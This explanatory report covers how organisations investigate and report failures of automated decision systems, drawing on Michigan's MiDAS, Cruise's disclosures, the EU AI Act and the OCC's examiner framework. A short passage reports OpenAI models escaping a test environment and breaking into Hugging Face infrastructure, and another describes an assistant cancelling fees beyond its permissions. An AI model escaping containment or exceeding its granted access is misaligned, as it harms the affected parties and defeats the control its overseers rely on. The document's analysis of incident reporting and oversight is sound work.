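Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff, had appealed a demand for $19,910 on time. The agency seized his tax refund anyway, then concluded three months later that he had been entitled to his benefits. It returned the money. An agency can prevent this kind of harm by automatically suspending collection whenever someone disputes a finding.

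The settlement reached only a small share of the people accused. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) gives the agency's estimate of about 40,000 wrongly accused people, but only those who lost money without a chance to be heard could qualify. A 2019 ruling had reduced the number further by applying a six-month deadline for suing, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, from the claimants' lawyers at Pitt Law, puts the number who could share the money at more than 3,000. That is an average of less than $6,700 each, before any legal fees.

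According to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), payments were due in the first quarter of 2024. That was more than eight years after the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had stopped the automated findings. The old computer system was still in place after the lawsuit's main rulings, and in December 2023 the agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described its replacement as a future project.

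### Sizing the harm and finding the people

A lookback starts with the decisions the failure could have affected. Suppose a lender's affordability guardrail stops running for nine days and nobody notices. If the lender makes 4,000 decisions a day, the failure could have affected 36,000, although most of them would have been right with or without the guardrail.

To estimate the harm quickly, the lender can draw a random sample of 300 and have people compare each decision with the original documents. If they find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Srivastava gives the general formula. After *n* checks without an error, the upper limit at 95% confidence is:

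1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 checks, that is just under 1%, or about 360 of the 36,000 people. A sample with no errors therefore rules out a failure on Michigan's scale, but several hundred decisions could still be wrong.

If the sample contains six errors, the best estimate is 2%, or 720 people. With so few errors, the true number could be from about 270 to 1,550. That range is precise enough for the lender to assign staff, set aside money and report to a regulator. But the lender knows the names of only six of the people affected, and it can't write to the other 700 or so until it has searched all 36,000 decisions.

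After an outage, the lender can run the restored guardrail on all 36,000 decisions. Suppose the guardrail holds 2,000 for review. At 35 reviews a day, one person would need 57 working days to check those by hand, compared with 1,029 for all 36,000. The lender should then check a sample of the 34,000 that the guardrail cleared, in case it missed some errors. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, up to about 340 of the cleared decisions could still be wrong. A sample of about 3,000 with no errors would lower that limit to 34.

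When a guardrail misses an error, the lender has to find other affected cases by searching for signs of the cause, because the same guardrail would pass those cases again. For the misread payslips, it could look for every document that states an annual salary and every applicant whose recorded income is several times the deposits in her bank account. Since nobody knows when the misses began, the search has to go back at least to the last change in the model or the form, with a sample from before that date to check whether the problem started earlier.

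When most of a system's decisions are wrong, cancelling them all may be better. Michigan upheld only about 6,000 of its 40,195 automated findings. It could have withdrawn all the findings in 2015 and reopened those with separate evidence of intent. Some people who had committed fraud would have gained time, but tens of thousands of others would not have waited up to two years for the agency to clear them.

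The lender also has to reach the people it finds. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff in the federal case, said she never received her fraud notices because she had moved. When the agency reconsidered her case in 2016, it mailed her the new decision, which came back as undeliverable. The following year she signed a court agreement admitting the fraud and promising to pay $6,793.70, although she maintained in the lawsuit that she had made an honest mistake. When mail is returned, the lender should call the person or search for a new address, particularly if bad addresses helped cause the original error.

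Other departments need to know about the lookback too. In January 2017 the agency went to court to stop Cahoo from clearing her debt through bankruptcy, on the grounds that she had committed fraud. It issued a new decision on her case about a month later.

### What Cruise knew and whom it told

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

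Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback because it clears the road after a minor collision. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and lost track of the pedestrian. Like Knight Capital's rollback, the fallback made the failure worse because it relied on a wrong assumption about what had happened.

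Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's response. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video without explaining it. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

| Audience | What Cruise provided |
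|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator | A video meeting on 3 October, then two written crash reports that left out the dragging |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | A video meeting on 3 October. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. |
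| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services | A phone call on 3 October that did not mention the dragging, and the full video on 19 October |
| Journalists | A statement that left out the dragging, and a clip that ended before it |

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had deliberately deceived them. The firm worked for Cruise, so its conclusion about intent deserves some caution. In a later criminal case, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

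The sanctions for the driving and for the disclosure were quite different:

| Date | Action | Driving or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Both: it found the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change how they respond to a crash | Driving, though a recall is a repair and not a penalty |
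| June 2024 | CPUC approves a $112,500 penalty | Disclosure |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million penalty | Disclosure |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that postpones prosecution | Disclosure |

All three of Cruise's financial penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for what it told regulators or left out. Losing its permits did far more damage, since Cruise could no longer run driverless cars in California. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

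Cruise could have avoided the disclosure penalties without finishing its investigation. One sentence on 3 October saying that the car had moved again with the pedestrian underneath would have been enough to alert regulators. A bank's first report can be just as short. The bank might report that a guardrail failed for nine days, that six of 300 sampled decisions were wrong, that the cause is unknown, and that it will send the next update on Friday. Someone who has seen the underlying evidence should check the report for omissions before the bank sends it, and the bank should correct it as soon as it learns more. The EU AI Act sets its own deadlines for such reports.

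### Preserving the evidence

Investigators can establish what happened only if the organisation saves the evidence before anyone repairs the system. For the misread payslip, a lender would need:

| Evidence | What to save |
|---|---|
| Input | The original payslip, because the extracted income is already wrong |
| Output | The extracted income, the risk score, the guardrail's verdict and the final decision |
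| Model version | The exact model, its instructions and its settings on that date |
| Rule version | The debt cap and any exceptions then in force |
| Human actions | Who opened the file, what the screen displayed and what the person changed |
| Timeline | The first affected decision, the first warning, the shutdown and the repair |

Michigan's records show why human actions need their own entry. MiDAS labeled any step the computer had taken "batch", and a staff member's involvement was visible only if that person had edited the file. An agency witness said an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, but the steps were labeled "batch", took several seconds in all, and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Without those labels and times, the court would have had little evidence against the witness's account.

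Evidence about a language model can disappear faster. The vendor may update the model or withdraw the old version, and the model may give a different answer when it reads the same payslip again. The lender should save the original output immediately, ask the vendor to keep the old version available, and rerun the payslip many times to see how often the error recurs.

### Establishing the cause

Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, in which doctors reconstruct a death or complication to learn from it without blaming individuals. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for medical AI. Staff detect an event, record it on a standard form and preserve the evidence. A group with varied expertise then reviews the case and tracks the corrective action, which must have an owner and a timeline.

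The reviewers classify each case by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. This keeps them from confusing the circumstances that exposed a weakness with the weakness itself. In one example, a patient's pill bottle says to take methotrexate daily. The drug is normally taken weekly for her condition, and a daily dose can be fatal. The AI model recommends a refill as printed. The trigger is the bottle's label, and the mechanism is the model's reliance on it. Correcting this label would leave the next patient at risk, so the proposed remedies include a fixed rule that checks how often the patient takes the drug.

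The same four headings fit other kinds of decision:

| | Misread payslip | MiDAS | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Payslip states annual pay | Employer reports wages by quarter | Another car throws a pedestrian into the car's path |
| Mechanism | Model reads it as monthly pay, and the debt rule uses the same figure | System averages the wages and treats silence as intent | Software mistakes the impact for a side collision |
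| Effect | Unaffordable loan | Fraud penalty and seized refund | Car pulls over and drags her |
| Corrective action | Compare income with bank deposits | Require weekly wages and evidence of intent | Keep the car still after such an impact |

Mui and colleagues want the review to avoid blame but preserve accountability. If logs are missing or nobody can reproduce the error, the reviewers still classify the case and record the gap as a weakness that someone has to fix. Mui and colleagues also want the review group to be independent of the AI's developers and vendors. For a bank, that would exclude the team that built the loan system and the company that supplied the model.

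The method has had little testing. Mui and colleagues applied it to five illustrative cases involving medication. Two reviewers, who had both helped write the paper, agreed on all 20 classifications. Outside reviewers with messier cases may well agree less, and nobody has yet tested whether the reviews prevent repeat failures.

### Proving that the repair works

Srivastava's R-BED framework has six stages for handling a failure: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. A team can't claim to have completed a stage until it has met that stage's conditions. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, someone outside the team that made the fix must verify it.

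An organisation should contain a continuing failure before reproducing it in a separate test environment. R-BED lists these two steps in the opposite order, but Knight Capital kept losing money while its staff looked for the fault with the router still connected.

Srivastava shows how verification might work using an invented customer-service agent that must not issue refunds above a set limit. Before testing, its owners decide they must be 95% confident that no more than 10% of forced attempts would succeed. In the first test, none of 25 attempts succeeds, but the true success rate could still be as high as 13.7%, so the result is inconclusive. The developers add an independent check on the payment server, and a separate team finds that none of 60 attempts succeeds. The upper bound on the success rate falls to 6%, which meets the target for a small pilot, though a 10% tolerance would be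 far too lax for a bank's live payments.

The verifier should also run the test cases with the new check switched off. If the system still stops every bad refund, something else is catching them, and the test provides no evidence that the repair works. If a language model makes an error only some of the time, the verifier needs 299 independent runs on varied payslips, all without that error, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

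Under R-BED, the learning stage must change at least one thing about how the organisation evaluates the system. The simplest change is to keep the failed case as a permanent test. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) builds an evaluation method around this idea. A small trial at a financial institution's digital reception desk also gives some reason to test close variants of the failed case. The system averaged 23.15 out of 24, yet its scores for the same question differed between Mandarin, Cantonese and English in 14 of 27 groups. Meng works for a technology company, and the trial did not establish that the method reduces failures.

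R-BED has even less evidence behind it. Srivastava's refund figures are invented, and a script confirms only that the arithmetic is right. The paper lists seven hypotheses for future testing, including that independent teams find failures that a system's own developers miss. Until someone tests them, the case for the six stages is that each one guards against a mistake that organisations have made.

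### When to close an investigation

An organisation under pressure to move on may close an investigation once the system is running again. It should first be able to show that:

- The stated cause explains the known errors, and investigators have reproduced it or recorded why they could not.
- The start and end dates rest on evidence, including a sample of decisions from just outside them.
- Staff have searched all exposed decisions, and a random sample of those they cleared puts an upper limit on the errors that remain.
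- The organisation has reversed the wrong decisions, returned the money and followed up every undelivered letter.
- Someone outside the repair team has tested the repair against a target set in advance.
- The failed case is now a permanent test, and an alert with a named owner would catch a recurrence.
- Regulators and affected customers have received corrections to anything in earlier reports that turned out to be wrong or incomplete.

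Some of these may be impossible, for instance because a vendor has deleted the old model. In that case, a senior manager who was not responsible for the system should decide whether to close the investigation, and should record what remains unknown and what new evidence would reopen it.

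## Stopping, correcting and reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets deadlines for telling regulators about serious harm caused by AI, something Cruise failed to do clearly. It also divides the work of stopping and repairing a faulty system between the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A software company that sells a credit-scoring system is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds its own system is both.

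### Systems the duties cover

These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page cites credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example. Annex III of the Act also lists systems that decide who gets public benefits, and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance.

Two of the worst failures in this report would probably fall outside the Act. Annex III makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud, so a modern version of Bank of America's filter would probably not count as high-risk. MiDAS might not count as AI, because the Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate an output, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. An agency could therefore avoid these duties by using rule-based software, even if that software harms many people.

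### Stopping and correcting a system

Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. For a lender, this presumably means that unfinished applications are left undecided, not refused. Some biometric systems also need two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for loans.

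The deployer has to supply the people. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they need competence, training, authority and support. The deployer also has to monitor the system, and two kinds of discovery oblige it to act:

- If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without undue delay.
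- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty.

A bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial law counts as having met the monitoring duty. The wording mentions only monitoring, so a cautious bank would assume that it still has to suspend a risky system and tell the authority.

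Under *Article 20* of the EU AI Act, a provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem.

Both companies need records for this. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law requires. Six months is short for a miss that nobody notices, since MiDAS made automated fraud findings for 22 months. The Act also doesn't specifically require a lender to save original documents such as payslips.

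### Serious incidents and their deadlines

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition. An incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
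- serious harm to property or the environment

Lenders and benefit agencies will mostly deal with breaches of fundamental rights, because a discriminatory refusal can break EU equality law. An unaffordable loan caused by a misread payslip could ruin the borrower, but it probably wouldn't count as such a breach.

The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. The text of the law in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, published by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sets three limits:

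| Incident | When the provider must report | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights | Immediately after it establishes that the AI caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely | 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| Death | Immediately after it establishes or suspects that the AI caused it | 10 days after awareness |
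| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | Immediately | 2 days after awareness |

The duty to report immediately can begin much earlier than day 15, so a provider that waits until then may already be late. It can file an incomplete report before finishing its investigation and complete the report later.

Under Article 73, the provider must also tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The provider can still meet its duty to correct the system immediately. It can disable the system, save a copy, tell the authority what it plans to change and then install the repair. Article 73 does not require it to wait for permission.

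*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A software executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expects orders to correct systems to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. A bank with no fallback would be especially vulnerable to such an order.

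### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, on 27 July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed most of them. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the reasons, which include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which National Law Review confirms include credit assessment
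- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices

The delay covers Articles 12, 14, 19, 20 and 26, but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the Act. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk has also been postponed. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't directly address this mismatch. The most natural reading is that nobody has to report a credit-scoring failure under Article 73 until 2 December 2027.

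Many systems will be exempt for longer. The Act won't apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, this exemption covers a type and model of system, so a vendor can keep selling new copies of an old one. A bank could still be using an unchanged 2026 scoring system in 2032 with no duty to report its failures. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as benefit agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

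The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November. The guidance was still a draft on 30 May 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version since. A bank should check for a final version before relying on the draft.

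The draft interprets the law broadly. According to Latham & Watkins, it treats an indirect link between the AI and the harm as enough to require a report, even when a person made the final decision. Its examples include a loan refused because of a flawed AI assessment. A bank would have to report such a refusal even if a loan officer had signed it.

### Six weeks of discriminatory refusals

Suppose a vendor starts selling a new credit-scoring system in December 2027, after the rules take effect, and a bank installs it the following month. The model counts a fall in income against an applicant. This disadvantages women who have recently taken maternity leave, so the system includes a guardrail that sends any refusal of such an applicant to a loan officer.

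On 24 January 2028, the vendor installs an update that renames the field for maternity leave. The guardrail keeps checking the old field, finds it empty and lets every refusal through. Six weeks later, on 6 March, an auditor reading a random sample of refusals notices three women who had recently returned to work.

EU law prohibits sex discrimination in access to services, including worse treatment because of maternity, so the refusals are probably a serious incident. The two companies might respond as follows:

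| Date in 2028 | Bank | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | Stops using the system, saves the logs, and informs the vendor and then the authority | Saves a copy of the faulty version |
| Tuesday 7 March | Decides new applications by hand | Reproduces the error on a separate copy and concludes that the update probably caused the refusals |
| Wednesday 8 March | Starts searching six weeks of refusals | Files an initial report and warns other banks that use the system |
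| Friday 10 March | Gives the vendor the first results of its search | Tells the authority what it will change, then installs the repair |
| Wednesday 15 March | Answers the authority's questions | Has heard by now if the authority is ordering a recall or other measures |
| Tuesday 21 March | Continues its search | Would have had to report by now even if the cause were still uncertain |

For a bank, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. It must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It must also notify the Commission and, because this incident concerns fundamental rights, the national bodies that protect those rights.

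Article 26 requires the bank to suspend use of the whole system, so switching off automatic refusals isn't enough. If the bank receives 500 applications a day and each reviewer can handle 35, it needs 15 reviewers. The Act doesn't limit how long applicants can wait during the suspension, so the bank has to set its own deadlines for undecided cases or follow those in other laws.

The vendor's 15-day reporting limit may start before the vendor knows about the problem. The limit runs from the date the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, and the Act doesn't specify when the deployer's date applies. If the bank waited until 16 March to tell the vendor, the vendor might have only five days left. The contract should require the bank to notify the vendor of a failure on the day the bank discovers it.

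The limit could also be two days if the failure is a widespread infringement, which the Act defines to include the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three EU countries at once. If the update caused the same refusals at banks in Germany, Spain and Italy, the vendor should plan to report by 8 March. It may not know on the first day which other banks have the problem, so it needs an up-to-date list of customers and the version each one runs.

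If the bank had built the system itself, it would have the vendor's duties as well as its own. Article 73 reduces the reporting required of providers that already have equivalent duties under other EU laws, but they still have to report breaches of fundamental rights, so the bank would still have to report these refusals.

### When DORA and the GDPR also apply

The Act requires the companies to inform each other and the authorities, and to correct the system, but Articles 20, 26 and 73 don't require the bank to reopen the women's loan refusals. Under Article 86, a woman can ask the bank to explain the AI's role in its decision, but she has to know that she can.

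The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person affected can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human review it. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

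The bank normally has a month to respond to such a request. It should contact the women without waiting for them to ask, since most will assume the refusal was correct. If it finds 90 wrongful refusals among the 15,000 applications from those six weeks, three reviewers can reconsider all 90 in a day.

The GDPR also requires companies to report personal data breaches, generally within 72 hours. Here "breach" means a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. The renamed field caused discrimination but exposed nobody's data, so the bank probably wouldn't have to report it as a breach.

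The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, covers failures of their IT systems. An incident under DORA has to compromise the security of those systems and harm the firm's data or services. A badly tested update that leaves the systems secure probably doesn't qualify. But suppose an intruder had disabled the guardrail and copied applicants' files. The bank could then face three sets of deadlines:

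| Law | Who reports | What requires a report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Bank | An IT incident that is "major", judged by such things as the clients affected, the length of the disruption and the cost | 4 hours after the bank classifies it as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovery |
| GDPR | Bank | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after discovery |
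| AI Act | Vendor | A serious incident | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at most |

If the bank discovered the intrusion at 9 a.m. on 6 March and classified it as major at 3 p.m., its first DORA notice would be due by 7 p.m. that day. A second report would be due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second. The bank can use the same facts in all three sets of reports, but one person should check the reports against each other because regulators may compare them.

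DORA and the GDPR already apply, so a bank with this problem today might have to report the intrusion but not the discrimination. Their deadlines could change before 2028. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and creating a single portal for several kinds of report.

### Failures that nobody would have to report

A provider has to report immediately once it thinks its system probably caused the harm, which gives it a reason not to investigate too closely. The 15-day limit only partly solves this, because it starts when someone becomes aware of a serious incident, and an incident counts as serious only if the AI led to the harm. If the bank's auditor had never looked at the refusals, neither company would have known there was anything to report. Reporting under Article 73 therefore depends on good monitoring. The Commission has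 until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on how providers should monitor systems after selling them.

Near misses also fall outside the definition. If loan officers had caught all 90 refusals before the letters went out, there would have been no breach of anyone's rights and so no serious incident, even though the guardrail had failed in the same way. The bank must still suspend a system and inform the authority if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, which narrows this gap. But a bank might decide that its staff had removed the risk and not report the failure, even though another bank using the system might have less careful staff.

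*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidance assumes one system causes one event. It cites Germany's fuel market, where prices rose as sellers' pricing algorithms reacted to each other, without anyone arranging it. Something similar could happen in lending. One vendor's model might leave some foreign income out of its summaries, and another vendor's model might treat the shorter summaries as a sign of risk. Immigrants could then be refused loans at twice the usual rate, and each vendor could argue that its product worked as specified.

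This objection is stronger against the draft guidelines than against the Act, whose definition already includes harm that a system causes indirectly. Article 73 describes the guidelines as guidance to "facilitate compliance", so they also have less legal force than Fernández Ashman and colleagues suggest by calling them binding. The Omnibus offers some practical help by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give.

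They also complained that the draft gave outsiders and whistleblowers no clear way to report incidents. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most general AI models and some other systems, has since opened two reporting channels. According to Help Net Security, people who file complaints must identify themselves, while whistleblowers can stay anonymous. The whistleblower tool covers only companies the AI Office supervises, so an employee who noticed the discriminatory refusals at a bank would probably have to go to a national authority.

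The main argument against wider duties is that authorities could not handle the reports. If 2,000 lenders each reported one near miss a week, they would file 104,000 reports a year. At two hours per report, reading them would occupy about 130 full-time officials. Large numbers of minor reports could also hide the serious ones, just as the serious warnings were hidden among the 711 shown to Citigroup's trader. This concern is realistic, since the EU has already postponed the high-risk rules partly because countries were slow to set up their authorities.

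It is an argument against reporting every near miss separately, but not against collecting them. If the same lenders sent quarterly summaries, authorities would receive 8,000 documents a year, which ten officials could read at the same pace. The separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, already use a version of this idea. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a provider's report on a serious incident should include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as the total number of near misses. However, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no comprehensive analysis of when particular reporting designs are appropriate.

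### OpenAI's report to the AI Office

The rules for general-purpose models had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and informed the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

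The report shows that a large AI company will use the EU's channel, at least when an incident is already public. It is much weaker evidence that a lender would report a failure only its own auditor had noticed. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government testers and the companies involved. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under state law. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

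GovAI also points out that the EU rules did not require an independent outside investigation after OpenAI's report. Article 73 has the same weakness because it makes the provider investigate its own system. The authority can question the provider's findings, but it will often depend on the provider and the bank for evidence. In the maternity-leave case, a supervisor could check the vendor's explanation by asking for the saved copy of the faulty version and running the 90 applications through it.

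## How US bank examiners judge a bank's response

EU authorities will usually learn of an AI failure when a company reports it. US bank examiners can also look for failures themselves, because they inspect banks regularly and can ask for records. On 4 November 2026 the OCC, which supervises national banks, introduced a framework in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) for examiners to evaluate how banks use AI in everyday business. Much of the framework concerns what a bank does after a system fails.

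### A framework that binds no bank

The "super intelligence" in the framework's title means ordinary AI. The OCC (2026) uses the term for the technologies US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Federal agencies adopted it under Executive Order 14434, published on 2 October 2026. The term therefore covers a chatbot that answers questions about bank fees, as well as the software that helped the OCC write the framework. A person then reviewed, edited and approved the framework.

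The framework creates no duties. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Mayer Brown notes in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the wording is largely permissive, listing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Examiners must also adjust their questions to the bank's size and complexity.

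Law firms, which sell this kind of advice, nonetheless tell banks to prepare for those questions, and history supports them. The agencies' 2011 guidance on model risk (the risk of loss from models that are wrong or misused) was also not formally a rule, but the US Government Accountability Office later concluded that it was one in substance, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

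The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. At the same time, the OCC (2026) withdrew several older documents, including its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or other content. The OCC said this was because both are new and changing quickly.

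In the loan pipeline, the April guidance covered the model that estimates the customer's chance of default but not the language model that reads her payslip. American Banker's contributor thought the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models, but that it was dangerous to put nothing in its place. The November framework gives examiners questions to ask about the language model, but it still gives the bank no standard to meet.

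### Six pillars and four tiers

The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six pillars:

- Purpose: what the system may do.
- Risk: what happens if its output or action is wrong.
- Control: what prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions.
- Oversight: who monitors the system and who answers for it.
- Resilience: whether the bank can detect and contain a failure, recover from it and put right the harm, while keeping critical services running.
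- Assurance: what evidence shows that the controls still work.

The OCC also sorts uses of AI into four tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces them, with examples that the OCC offers as illustrations:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or money | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
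| 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision, while a person monitors | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries for credit memos |
| 4, low | No direct action and no exposure of customer or financial data | Staff productivity tools, general questions from employees |

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that determine the tier: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or money, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well the bank can explain its output, and where the system came from. There is no formula for combining them.

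Technical sophistication is not one of the seven factors. The OCC observes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank system like MiDAS could therefore fall in a high tier, even though the EU AI Act might not cover it. The examples put releasing a fraud hold in the top tier but don't mention placing one, which is what cut off Bank of America's customers. A bank that applied the seven factors itself would probably put both in the top tier.

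### What the framework covers when a system fails

A bank can begin by writing down what a system may do alone and when it must abstain or pass the matter to a person. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's suggestion that a bank state these limits "in terms that can be tested". "Helps customers with fees" is too vague to test. A testable rule would be that the assistant may quote a fee only after retrieving it from the current schedule, and must otherwise transfer the customer to staff. A tester can remove the schedule, ask for a fee and check whether the assistant transfers the customer. The OCC does not suggest a confidence level below which a system should abstain, so the bank has to set its own.

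An examiner may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the assistant cancels a fee for a customer who deserved a refund, although the bank never allowed it to cancel fees. The bank loses very little, but the same missing restriction would let the assistant cancel fees for anyone who asked persuasively. Crowell & Moring recommends logs that a bank can compare with the system's permissions. This comparison would reveal the first unauthorized cancellation before many more occurred.

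Human review has to be more than a formality. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity, and the authority to reject, modify, pause or halt an action. Cigna's doctors had the authority, but at 1.2 seconds per claim they can't have had the capacity. Under a similar OCC test, people who monitor a system without approving each action need a practical ability to intervene. An employee watching an agent send 40 payments a minute probably won't spot a bad one in time to stop it.

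The framework's most useful idea is that a system can run normally while doing harm. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* gives this as the reason for considering several ways to limit or stop a system. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. A circuit breaker stops the system automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, whereas a person usually has to trigger a kill switch. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on its account but no circuit breaker connected to it. Restricting permissions also helps, since an assistant that can only read the fee schedule can't alter an account.

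Greenberg Traurig concludes that banks should plan "for incorrect operation, not just outages". Many continuity plans are written for a server that stops responding. When a guardrail misses an error, the server keeps responding, so these plans would not trigger the fallback.

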